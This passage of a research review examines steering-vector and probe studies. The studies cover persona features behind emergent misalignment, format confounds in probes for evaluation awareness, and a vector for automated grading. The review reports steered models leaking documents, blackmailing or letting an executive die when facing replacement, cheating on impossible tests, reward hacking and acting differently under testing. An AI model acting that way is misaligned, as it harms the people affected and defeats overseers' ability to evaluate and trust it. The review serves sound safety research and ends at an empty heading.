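*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched more systematically for the texts behind such features. It ranked a million web documents by the average activity of 23 features that cause misalignment in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The top-ranked documents often came from opinion blogs and from fan pages about fictional characters. For the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, they were mostly about villains. Steering with that feature made 62% of answers misaligned and led the model to call itself a "harmful assistant".

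The leading documents for features related to sarcasm, by contrast, covered many topics and genres, and in some cases no topic accounted for more than 10% of them. They shared irony and mockery, so a label based on subject would miss what they had in common. These findings are correlations in a stand-in collection, used because the developers haven't published the models' training data. The documents may only resemble those the models learned from.

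A further experiment suggests that the character and form of these documents can be separated. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the original web pages, the answers often looked like web pages, with no clear rise in coherent misalignment. When they used the same material rewritten by GPT-4o mini as questions and answers, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers became misaligned while remaining mostly coherent. The chat format may have linked the villain to the assistant's role, or GPT-4o mini's wording may have contributed. Because the experiment used fine-tuning, it doesn't show that steering would separate character from form in the same way.

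The evidence suggests that the toxic persona feature represents a type of character that appears in several kinds of text. For the sarcasm and fiction features, it is harder to separate a character's voice from the register of a text. A crossed design, in which cruel and kind characters each speak in news reports, stories and chats, could help show whether a feature's activity depends on the character, the kind of text or one particular combination.

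### Too much strength

A change of voice may also be unrelated to a feature's source. Strong steering damages a model's output, and the model may then default to a few stock phrases that sound like a new voice. Jørgensen and Hansen describe even successful steering with features as "controlled damage".

This could partly explain the contemplative voice in Qwen, since it appeared with heavy repetition. Common checks for broken text would not have caught the problem. The one Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen borrowed from earlier work flags repeated words and very short answers, and it flagged nothing at +500. The toxic persona samples may be affected too, because Wang and colleagues used the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.

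When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three Qwen features at once, some recipes and instructions kept their layout but were filled with invented codes such as "(CCL)". This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. The kind of damage therefore depends on the direction as well as on how much the activations are disturbed. But they didn't check whether random directions also produce a contemplative voice or make a model speak as "we".

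Vetter and colleagues compared features chosen by their labels with random features for misalignment. In three models, they drew 50 random features from among those that misaligned fine-tuning had raised most. Counting only strengths that kept the text mostly coherent, each feature's highest misalignment rate averaged between 0.06% and 0.20% for the random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for those chosen by label. The labels therefore helped to find features that cause misalignment, even though most of the chosen features had little effect, and excessive strength alone can't explain the malicious answers.

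Excessive steering strength is also a poor explanation for Gemma's "we". At a strength of −100, only about 13% of the length of an average activation, 86.1% of answers already used the word, and the basic check found no broken text. Llama 3.1 8B also stayed coherent when steered. Raising a feature for encyclopedic talk about AI brought words such as "intelligence" and "consciousness" into 50% to 80% of its answers about recipes, engines and tyres, but its vocabulary stayed as varied as before.

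None of this identifies the source of Gemma's "we". Research papers and company websites often use the word, and example answers from post-training might too. Researchers could adapt the document search that Vetter and colleagues used, ranking texts by how far they move Gemma's activations in the direction that produces "we". If the top-ranked texts came mostly from one source, researchers could check whether steering also produces other traits of that source's style.

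## Separating exam format from the idea of being tested

If a language model can tell that someone is testing it, it may behave better in the test than in ordinary use. Safety researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and several groups have looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents it. But tests have lettered options, numbered parts or neat word problems, which are rare in ordinary requests to a chatbot, so a direction that separates tests from ordinary requests may only reflect format.

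*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real requests in Llama 3.3 70B. Its contrast set has 204 questions, such as "Do you know that you're undergoing an LLM benchmark test?", each with "Yes" or an equivalent as the positive answer and "No" or an equivalent as the negative one. Both halves have the same layout, so layout should cancel out. But researchers then usually check the resulting direction on benchmark questions and real user messages, which differ in layout, topic and wording as well as purpose.

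A model can remark on exam format without remarking that it is being evaluated, and vice versa. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to search the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B for remarks that the prompt looks like a test question and for remarks that someone is trying to evaluate the model. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, 34.5% of the answers included the first kind of remark and none included the second. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, 0.5% included the first kind and 14.0% the second.

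The idea of being tested also covers different kinds of test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries.

### The crossed design

A crossed design varies two properties independently, so that every combination occurs. For layout and purpose, that means four groups of prompts. With b for what all the prompts share, f for exam layout, t for being in a test and i for the interaction of the two, the average activations are:

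| | Test | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| Exam layout | b + t + f + i | b + f |
| Conversational layout | b + t | b |

Someone who compares only benchmark questions with ordinary chat subtracts the bottom right cell from the top left and gets t + f + i. With all four cells, the difference between test and ordinary request can be taken separately in each row and then averaged:

½[(t + i) + t] = t + ½i

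As in any contrast set balanced for layout, f cancels and half of i remains. Subtracting the bottom row's difference from the top row's gives i, which shows whether the model represents a test differently when it looks like an exam. The same method works for any concept and format if someone can find or write good examples for all four cells.

### Four kinds of prompt

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such a dataset for Llama 3.1 8B. The tests in exam layout came from MMLU and two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The ordinary requests were the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, put ordinary requests into exam layout by selecting those that suited a benchmark format and rewriting them as multiple-choice questions or structured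 word problems. For tests in conversational layout, Devbunova used the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a dataset that tests whether models can follow a conversation.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113, so length could have distinguished them. Devbunova therefore selected messages whose lengths matched those of the benchmark questions, leaving 1,076 prompts of each kind. The matching covered only these two groups, and the rewritten requests were slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter.

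The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the last token. Devbunova trained one version on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, and another on all four groups. The table shows how often each version, using activations from layer 24, classified a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Source | Trained on two groups | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, exam layout | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
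| Test, conversational layout | MuTual | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary request, exam layout | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary request, conversational layout | ShareGPT | 0% | 0% |

The first probe's output tracked the layout almost perfectly and did not depend on where the request came from. The results were nearly the same in the other layers tested, from layer 8 to layer 31.

Tone had hardly any effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in an academic tone but left them as free text, the first probe classified about 0% of them as tests. With both an academic tone and an exam layout, it classified 88% to 91% as tests, slightly fewer than with the layout alone. An academic tone therefore can't explain the 94.5%.

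Small details of the layout affected the first probe. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer when it rewrote a request, and before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites. The probe reads the last token, so the way a prompt ends may affect it more than the rest of the layout does.

### What the corrected probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that training on all four groups lets the probe learn the real difference between a test and ordinary use. The MuTual dialogues make this doubtful. They come from English listening exams for Chinese students (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *MuTual*). One begins with a man saying "Ma'am, you forgot your phone." On its own, that line contains no question, task or other sign of a test, so it is hard to see how a model could know it came from one. The first probe's 0% on these lines is arguably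 the right answer.

The second probe's 100% is then suspicious, because a probe could reach that score by recognising MuTual. It was trained on 80% of the prompts and scored on the rest, so its training data included many MuTual lines. These are short, scripted sentences in simple English, spoken to another person rather than to a chatbot. Each also begins with "M:" or "F:" in the original dataset, and that label, if it was kept, would be enough to identify the source.

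Something similar could explain the drop from 94.5% to 7.2%. People preparing tests wrote the benchmark questions, while DeepSeek-V3 produced the rewritten requests. A probe trained on both might tell them apart by DeepSeek's style, or by what ChatGPT users tend to ask about. A stricter check would be to train the probe on MuTual and test it on a different set of conversational test items, with another model doing the rewriting.

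Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests. This is further evidence that the second probe had not learned a general idea of testing, although a harmful request in plain sentences could just as well come from a real user.

Counting the 94.5% as errors is also a problem. The original requests came from users, but the model was given a question with four lettered options, which is good evidence of a test. If the model inferred that it was being tested, a probe that read the model correctly would flag the prompt too. The crossed design shows what the probe responds to, but not whether the model also mistakes these prompts for tests, because the labels record only where a prompt came from.

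In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models classify Devbunova's prompts. They report AUROC, the probability that a random test prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.644 on a separate set of chat transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed data, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Both models rated nearly everything in exam layout as a test, whatever its origin. The best score on the crossed data in 32 runs was 0.622.

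So the models' own answers share the probe's fault of following layout. However, the MuTual lines also count as tests here, so a model that sensibly calls them ordinary conversation loses points.

Nayan and colleagues also scored ten Gemma models with directions that were computed from matched pairs of questions and not trained on the crossed data. At the best layer, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75, which is better than the models' own answers and suggests that some information remains when the layout changes. But picking the best of 25 or more layers raises the score, and the average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60.

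The crossed data also help check sparse autoencoder features. One feature in Gemma 3 1B doesn't represent being tested, even though it was more active on test prompts than on ordinary ones (23.1 against 15.9). Across the four cells and their academic rewrites, it averaged 1.6 on real benchmark questions, 44.6 on MuTual lines and 46.6 on ordinary requests in an academic tone. Another feature averaged 12.3 on real benchmark questions and below 2 on everything else. Its associated words include "Statements", so it may respond to a phrase common in exam questions.

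### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

The contrast set can go wrong even when layout and content are identical in both halves. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) put the same tasks after different introductions. Six said the model was being evaluated, such as in a monitored trial, a benchmark or a certification. Another six described ordinary use, such as a private chat or a request through a company's app. Pairing each evaluation introduction with each ordinary-use one gave 36 differences of means.

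Directions computed from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they came from the same pair of introductions. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37. A single task recovered a pair's direction with a cosine similarity of 0.99. These results match the simple sum, because the tasks cancel and leave only the difference between the two paragraphs in a pair.

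Noël also found that about 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all 36, while 40% depended on the wording of the evaluation introduction and 32% on the wording of the ordinary-use introduction. If these parts are perpendicular, two directions that share neither introduction should have a cosine of only about 0.27. The average cosine is higher because two in seven of the pairs share an introduction.

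A common part of 27% is far more than chance would produce. It could be the idea of being tested, or something less interesting, such as the presence of an institution. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, since a monitored trial involves supervisors while a leaderboard involves competition, and a model may well represent these differently. The disagreement becomes a problem when a researcher picks one wording and treats the result as a measurement of evaluation awareness in general.

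Two earlier studies had done this to compare models of different sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the signal grew steadily with size across 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and found trends that either rose and fell or only fell as models got larger.

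Noël could produce either result by changing the introductions. In four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, three directions gave correlations of −0.82, −0.02 and +0.94 with the logarithm of model size. All three used the same description of a monitored trial and differed only in how they described ordinary use. Across all 36 directions, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

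These values seem to be more than noise, even though four models are very few for a correlation. When Noël recalculated the slopes on separate halves of the test prompts, the two sets had a correlation of 0.78, so a given wording tends to produce the same trend again. Directions in the Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families also gave both positive and negative trends. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the Qwen 2.5 scores. Much more came from different introductions ranking the models differently, so adding introductions would help, but more test prompts would make little difference.

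### A test set that gives itself away

The prompts used to score a direction can contain their own confound. Noël used 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which many studies use. The prompts labelled as tests are mostly multiple-choice questions, and those labelled as ordinary use are real requests. A classifier that only counted words, without using a language model's activations, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Informative words included "choices" for the tests and "write" and "message" for ordinary use. Any direction that responds to multiple-choice layout will do well on this dataset.

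Noël tested how well a meaningless direction could score by randomly swapping the positive and negative answers in Manek's contrast set before averaging. A direction's score in these studies is the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer. Across four Qwen models and two prompt formats, the scrambled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. The result in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* held up better. Correcting for the choice of the best layer lowered its correlation with model size only from 0.60 to 0.56, though Noël couldn't repeat the scrambling test on those models.

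The same dataset weakens an argument by Nayan and colleagues that models represent testing independently of format. A logistic-regression probe for Gemma 2 9B kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts, while the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But the rewrites added the same text to every prompt, such as an instruction to answer in a particular data format. Multiple-choice questions stayed multiple-choice, so a probe that detected layout would also have scored well. A difference-of-means probe stayed near chance.

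### Do larger models rely less on format?

Perhaps layout misleads only small models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked six models to decide whether each of 400 prompts came from a test and to explain their reasoning. A larger Llama model then sorted the explanations by their main reason. The table shows the share of explanations in each category, leaving out a few that fitted none of them.

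| Model | Layout | Artificial details | Recognising a benchmark | Working out the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.5% | 52.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 38.5% | 51.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5% | 58.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.5% | 39.0% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.5% | 32.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 28.0% | 32.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

Singh and Chaudhary group layout with artificial details, such as invented company names and simplified variable names. The combined figure falls from at least 90% in the three smallest models to between 60% and 66% in the two largest, which they take as evidence of a shift from format to context.

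But most of the fall is in the artificial details. Between Gemma 3 4B and 12B, their share dropped by 26 points, while the share for layout dropped by only 2. Recognising a benchmark isn't really context either, since a model that remembers a GSM8K question has identified its source. Only the explanations in the last column clearly involve thinking about why someone is asking, and even in the largest models they make up less than a fifth of the total.

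The reasons the models gave may also not be what determined their answers. Singh and Chaudhary partly addressed this by estimating how much each token of a prompt contributed to the decision. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. The larger model therefore drew on more of the prompt, which could include more of its layout.

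Layout still matters in at least one model well above this size, Qwen3.5-27B, which often wrote that MMLU items looked like test questions. Wording can matter too. The LessWrong post *rephrasing reduces eval awareness* reports preliminary work in which rephrasing mathematics questions reduced at least some forms of evaluation awareness. Longer agentic tasks may have no exam layout to notice, and *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that awareness in these tasks depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Larger models may respond to new cues as well as the old ones.

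### Reading the direction and steering with it

The evidence so far concerns what a direction detects. A direction that detects a concept poorly can still steer a model well, and vice versa, so claims about steering need separate evidence.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared exam format with the idea of being tested, using open models. It took 16 pairs of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026), where a steering vector made a specially trained model behave during tests as it did in ordinary use. In each pair, one prompt contained a phrase such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and the other a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user".

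The resulting direction separated benchmark prompts from real requests in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But it barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. The models rarely made such remarks, which makes a strong correlation harder to find.

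Steering with the same direction nevertheless made the remarks much more common. On a scale from 0 to 3, their average score rose by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. The vector might change what the model infers about its situation, or it might just make words such as "evaluator" more likely, since those words distinguish the two halves of the contrast set.

Steering increased the remarks even in the Olmo base models, so post-training can't be the only source of the effect. With the same contrast set throughout, the direction changed during the first stage of post-training and hardly changed after that. The cosine between the directions before and after that first stage was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one.

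Donnelly and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on the model talking about testing. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test. Then they steered it at six layers with the direction from the same 16 pairs, or told it in the prompt whether it was in a test. The table shows how often the symbol appeared.

| Prompts | Unsteered | Steered towards test | Steered towards ordinary use | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test |
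|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 100% | 79.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Real user requests | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The first column supports the suspicion that a model can infer from the layout that it is being tested. MMLU questions almost always produced the symbol and HarmBench requests rarely did, although both are tests. Some of this difference may come from training on benchmark answers that already contained the symbol. The last column shows that the symbol stands for more than layout, because a plain statement that this was not a test almost completely removed it from answers to exam questions.

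Steering had a clear effect both ways, but it did much less than the statement to override an exam layout. Used as a probe just before the model began to reason, the same direction predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of 0.485 over four datasets, which is no better than chance. It reached 0.931 on one of them, a set of reasoning puzzles called BBH, but every prompt there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

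Steering can change behaviour too. Nayan and colleagues added a direction for testing at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's score for telling test transcripts from ordinary ones fell from 0.676 to 0.552. A random control of the same size changed the score by 0.009. Steering towards testing also raised the model's compliance with harmful requests by about 7.5 points, and steering towards ordinary use lowered it by about the same amount. We would expect the opposite if the model behaved better when it detected a test. The vector may have carried something besides the idea of a test, as may the vector for automated grading.

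None of these experiments counted lettered options or other exam conventions in the steered text. Heidari, Donnelly and their colleagues used vectors from pairs with matching layouts, so f should have cancelled, but the model might still associate tests with exams. Devbunova's first probe clearly detects exam layout, but nobody has added its weights to the activations to see whether the model then writes an exam.

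The four cells could settle both questions. Researchers could use them to compute one vector for layout and another for purpose, add each to the same plain requests, and count exam conventions and remarks about testing separately. If the purpose vector still produced lettered options, the imbalance in the contrast set could no longer explain them, and an association inside the model would be a more likely cause. Each cell would need text from several sources, because otherwise the purpose vector might represent features specific to MuTual.

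## A vector for automated grading that also changed harmful behaviour

In the experiments on evaluation awareness, steering mostly changed how often a model treated a prompt as a test. A vector for who grades the answer had much wider effects. In *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, researchers steered the open model Qwen3.6-27B between the idea that a script will check its answer and the idea that a person will. Steering towards the script made the model more violent in some test scenarios and less agreeable in conversation, although the two halves of the contrast set used to build the vector differed only in a note about grading.

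### Building and testing the vector

The contrast set had 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, such as a simple coding problem. In a typical pair, one prompt included a note that a script would check the answer against the correct one, and the other included a note that a person would read the answer and rate its quality. The wording and position of the notes varied, with "checker" or "verifier program" sometimes replacing "script".

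The researchers computed a difference of means at layer 36, using the activation just before the model starts its reasoning, and added it to that layer at every token. Positive strengths steer towards the script and negative ones towards the person. The highest strengths often degraded the model, so the middle of the range matters most. Each task appeared in both halves of the contrast set, so its layout should cancel and is unlikely to be the reason if steering brings out exam conventions.

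The first three tests in the table are scenarios from earlier research in which Anthropic found leading models taking harmful actions. The model works as an agent with an explicit goal and learns that it is about to be replaced. Depending on the test, it can then leak confidential documents, blackmail someone or let an executive called Kyle die.

| Test | Steered towards the script | Steered towards the person |
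|---|---|---|
| Murder scenario | More harm | Less harm |
| Corporate espionage scenario | More harm | Less harm |
| Blackmail scenario | Slightly less harm | No effect |
| Machiavelli (text adventure games) | More power-seeking, killing and physical harm; less deception and manipulation | The reverse |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Less accurate | More accurate at moderate strength |
| Chess against a very strong engine | More thought about cheating, but no clear rise in cheating | Much more fair play |
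| Personality questions | Less agreeable, less open, more Machiavellian | The reverse |
| Competition mathematics | Slightly less accurate | Slightly less accurate |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 15 of 100 attempts looked up the project's history | 6 of 100 did |
| Sycophancy (three benchmarks) | The same or less | More |
| Donation Bet (biased judgement) | More bias at low strength, less at high strength | Less bias |
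| Refusals of harmful requests | No clear effect | No clear effect |

On the software tasks, steering in either direction led to about the same number of successful repairs. The researchers had accidentally left each project's later history, including the correct repair, where the model could read it. Without steering, the model looked there in 11 of 100 attempts.

Two other tests of cheating gave opposite results. In School of Reward Hacks, each task comes with a grading rule that a poor answer can satisfy. Steering towards the person made the model more willing to give a better answer even if it scored lower. In ImpossibleBench, where a program can pass its tests only by cheating, the same steering made the model cheat more. It usually explained at length that the user had asked for every test to pass and that there was no other way. The researchers suspect that the model cheated more partly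 because it expected the user to read these explanations, which would make the cheating less harmful, and partly because it was more sycophantic.

They have less confidence in the ImpossibleBench result and the last three rows of the table, which come from early attempts, but included them to avoid cherry-picking. Given these results, "degrades alignment" describes only part of what the vector did. The model became more violent and cheated more in some settings, but also became less deceptive in games and, if anything, less sycophantic.

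### Signs of exam conventions

TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong, and the main version here was multiple choice, with one correct answer per question. Steering towards the script increased the share of questions on which the model chose an answer it knew to be false. In these cases, the model reasoned that the question looked like it came from a trivia test and that common misconceptions are often the right answers on such tests, so it should choose the misconception.

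This idea about trivia tests is mistaken, but it concerns a kind of text, and it overrode the model's knowledge of the subject. The vector may not have introduced it, though. The questions already had a multiple-choice layout, and according to the researchers, Qwen often generates guesses about whether a TruthfulQA question comes from MMLU, *Jeopardy!* or TruthfulQA itself. Steering may have made the model rely more on a guess it would have made anyway. Checking this would require counting the remarks about trivia at each steering strength.

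The mathematics test shows the opposite change. It used 33 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, with four attempts at each. The automatic grader accepted only final answers inside a typeset box, a common convention in competition solutions. With strong steering towards the person, the model more often formatted its answer wrongly or never committed to one. Instead, it wrote warm, conversational prose with phrases such as "that's just a guess" and "happy to dive deeper". Because this change of register alone would have looked like a loss of mathematical ability, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the text.

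Steering also seemed to change how the model thought about other activities. In one adventure game, a vampire charges at the player with a sword. When steered towards the script, the model shot the vampire, reasoning that a shot to the head is usually the safest choice in games of this kind. When steered towards the person, it used supernatural charm instead, reasoning that a gunshot would violate norms. In the chess test, strong steering towards the person led the model to suggest treating the engine "as a teacher". These are selected examples, and the vampire scene really was part of a text adventure.

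The researchers used the J-Lens to estimate which words the vector makes more likely. It returned code formatting and words about computers, robots and automation for the direction towards the script. The results for the direction towards the person included "thoughtful", "insightful" and "warmly", along with many tokens containing dashes. The words for the script seem more related to software than to exam papers. The J-Lens results were also of little help in predicting the changes in behaviour, as Claude Fable 5.1 predicted the test results no better from these words than from a description of the contrast set.

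### Splitting grader from criterion

The typical pair of notes varies two things. The script checks for correctness, while the person judges overall quality. The reader who pointed this out also ran a replication with a crossed design, using 48 tasks and four kinds of note:

| | Judged on correctness | Judged on overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Machine grader | MC | MQ |
| Human grader | HC | HQ |

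Writing the average activation for each cell by its initials, the two directions are:

grader = ½[(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]

criterion = ½[(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]

Adding them gives MC − HQ, the contrast in the original post. The reader then compared the original vector with these directions and with several others built from different pairs of notes.

| Direction | Cosine with the original vector |
|---|---|
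| The original contrast, rebuilt (MC − HQ) | 0.86 |
| Criterion: correctness or overall quality | 0.76 |
| Grader: machine or human | 0.66 |
| Interaction of grader and criterion | 0.12 |
| Machine or human archives the answer, with no grading | 0.54 |
| Mechanical or warm style | 0.34 |
| Optimise the metric or serve its purpose | 0.28 |
| Benchmark or real-world task | 0.27 |
| A human will or won't read the answer | −0.23 |
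| Ruthless or ethical | 0.02 |
| Look for loopholes or avoid them | 0.01 |
| Anxious or relaxed | −0.01 |
| Grading mentioned or not mentioned | 0.00 |

About 87% of the original vector's length, or 76% of its squared length, lies in the plane of the grader and criterion directions. The rest could come from the original's different tasks and wordings, since even the rebuilt contrast had a cosine of only 0.86 with the original. The vector also points modestly towards a mechanical style, which fits the loss of warmth when steering towards the script and the conversational mathematics when steering towards the person.

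The vector's cosine with the ruthlessness direction is near zero, so the notes probably did not simply carry a direction for bad character into the vector. The cosine is weaker evidence about what the vector does, because the ruthlessness direction came from explicit instructions, such as to pursue an objective "regardless of collateral harm", and later layers might still derive a ruthless character from the idea of automated grading.

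### Steering with each part

Because the grader and criterion directions overlap, the reader removed from each the part that points along the other before steering. Each remaining vector had a cosine of about 0.45 with its original. Each table cell gives the result at the negative strength, then at the positive one. "Score gap" is the School of Reward Hacks measure of how far an answer favours the grading rule over general quality.

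| Strength | Vector | Murder | Leaking | Score gap | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | Original | 54%, 88% | 72%, 88% | 13, 23 | 87.0%, 82.3% |
| ±0.1 | Grader only | 72%, 72% | 72%, 72% | 12, 23 | 87.0%, 83.8% |
| ±0.1 | Criterion only | 56%, 78% | 50%, 92% | 18, 15 | 84.8%, 84.2% |
| ±0.1 | Random | 66%, 72% | 78%, 62% | 18, 17 | 84.1%, 85.1% |
| ±0.3 | Original | 14%, 84% | 34%, 92% | 5, 32 | 88.1%, 79.6% |
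| ±0.3 | Grader only | 32%, 74% | 82%, 90% | 8, 30 | 87.6%, 83.2% |
| ±0.3 | Criterion only | 22%, 92% | 38%, 92% | 11, 16 | 86.3%, 82.5% |
| ±0.3 | Random | 54%, 36% | 94%, 48% | 17, 14 | 85.3%, 85.7% |

At a strength of 0.1, harm in the agent scenarios changed with the criterion vector, while reward hacking changed with the grader vector. Changing the grader vector's strength from −0.1 to +0.1 left both harm rates at exactly 72%, but the same change to the criterion vector raised leaking by 42 points. The score gap widened with the grader vector but not with the criterion vector.

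The reader concluded that truthfulness and personality also depend on the grader, but this is less clear for truthfulness. At 0.1, accuracy fell by 3.2 points with the grader vector and 0.6 with the criterion vector, but at 0.3 it fell by 4.4 and 3.8. The murder results also distinguish the two vectors less clearly at 0.3, where the grader vector alone raised the rate from 32% to 74%.

All the harm rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs for each setting. With so few runs, a difference of 15 points between two rates could easily be chance. At 0.1, the original vector changed the leaking rate by 16 points, and the random vector changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

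At 0.3, the leaking rate was 94% with the random vector subtracted and 48% with it added, a difference of 46 points. The murder rate differed by 18 points, and both values were lower than at 0.1. The random vector hardly affected reward hacking or TruthfulQA, so the results on those tests are more trustworthy. The original and criterion vectors' 70-point effects on murder are still much larger than the random vector's, but one random vector can't show how much the effects of other directions would vary.

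Random vectors may also be too easy a comparison. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a partly machine-written news summary, that a vector contrasting a book on the top shelf with one on the bottom shelf changed blackmail rates in the open model GLM-5 about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically produced blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf prevented it and made the model more likely to remark that it was being tested. If this also applies to Qwen, the murder and espionage results might be weak evidence about grading in particular. Vectors for several unrelated contrasts would be a better test.

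*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* gives a similar warning about reward hacking, although it used directions to control what a model learned in training, not to steer the finished model. Without the intervention, the model cheated in 32.3% of cases. A random direction lowered the rate to 9.4%, while a direction for cheating and a direction contrasting vampires with werewolves both lowered it to zero.

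### Effects on personality

For the personality test, a model wrote 200 ordinary questions, 20 for each of ten traits, without naming the trait. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The reader's replication gave these averages at a strength of +0.3. No vector changed conscientiousness, neuroticism or resistance to shutdown.

| Vector | Agreeableness | Openness | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Power-seeking |
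|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 84 | 34 | 21 | 5 | 19 |
| Original | 62 | 68 | 34 | 30 | 5 | 33 |
| Grader only | 68 | 77 | 44 | 37 | 15 | 42 |
| Criterion only | 70 | 80 | 27 | 21 | 2 | 13 |
| Random | 78 | 87 | 31 | 23 | 2 | 24 |

The reader describes this as reproducing the original results, but Machiavellianism, one of the traits in the post's headline claim, stayed at 34 with the original vector. The effects of that vector's two parts may nearly cancel, since the grader vector raised Machiavellianism by 10 points and the criterion vector lowered it by 7. Both parts lowered agreeableness, and their combined effect was about the same as the original vector's. A vector can therefore carry two confounds whose effects offset each other on one measure and add up on another.

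The random vector changed no trait by more than 5 points, so the larger effects are probably specific to the grader and criterion. But the researchers had not validated the questions, and the scores are mainly useful for comparing one vector with another. On a separate multiple-choice personality test, they found weaker effects in the same directions.

### Prompts that mention no grader

Steering towards the script also means steering away from the person, and either could cause the harmful behaviour. In the comments on *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, the researchers tried to separate them using the same tasks with no note about grading. If N, H and A are the average activations with no note, the human note and the automated note, the comparison vectors are:

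HG = N − H

AG = N − A

HG − AG = A − H, the original vector

The two comparison vectors had similar lengths and a cosine similarity of about 0.8. If their lengths were equal, the difference between the vectors would be only 0.63 times as long as either one, because √(2 − 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63. So the two notes changed the activations in mostly the same way. The researchers suggest that the shared part represents the presence of a grader, which would cancel in the original vector. The reader had a cosine similarity of zero with merely mentioning grading, which supports this.

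They then steered with HG. Steering towards the human note reduced harm in the agent scenarios, as the original vector had done. Steering away from it didn't increase harm. In the Machiavelli games, steering away from it also didn't produce the rise in power-seeking and killing seen with the original vector at 0.3. Steering towards the human note in the games reduced physical harm. It also reduced deception, which the original vector had increased, and it raised suffering at the strongest setting.

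The researchers conclude that the harm comes mostly from the idea of an automated grader. This conclusion is a little too strong, because steering away from the human note with HG also steers away from having any grader. If a model behaves badly only when it expects some kind of grading, HG would prevent the harm even if moving away from the human mattered. The J-Lens words for this direction were also uninterpretable, including common Chinese tokens, so the direction may not have a clear meaning. Steering with AG would test the automated note more directly, but the researchers report steering results only for HG.

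### A separate persona or evidence about rewards

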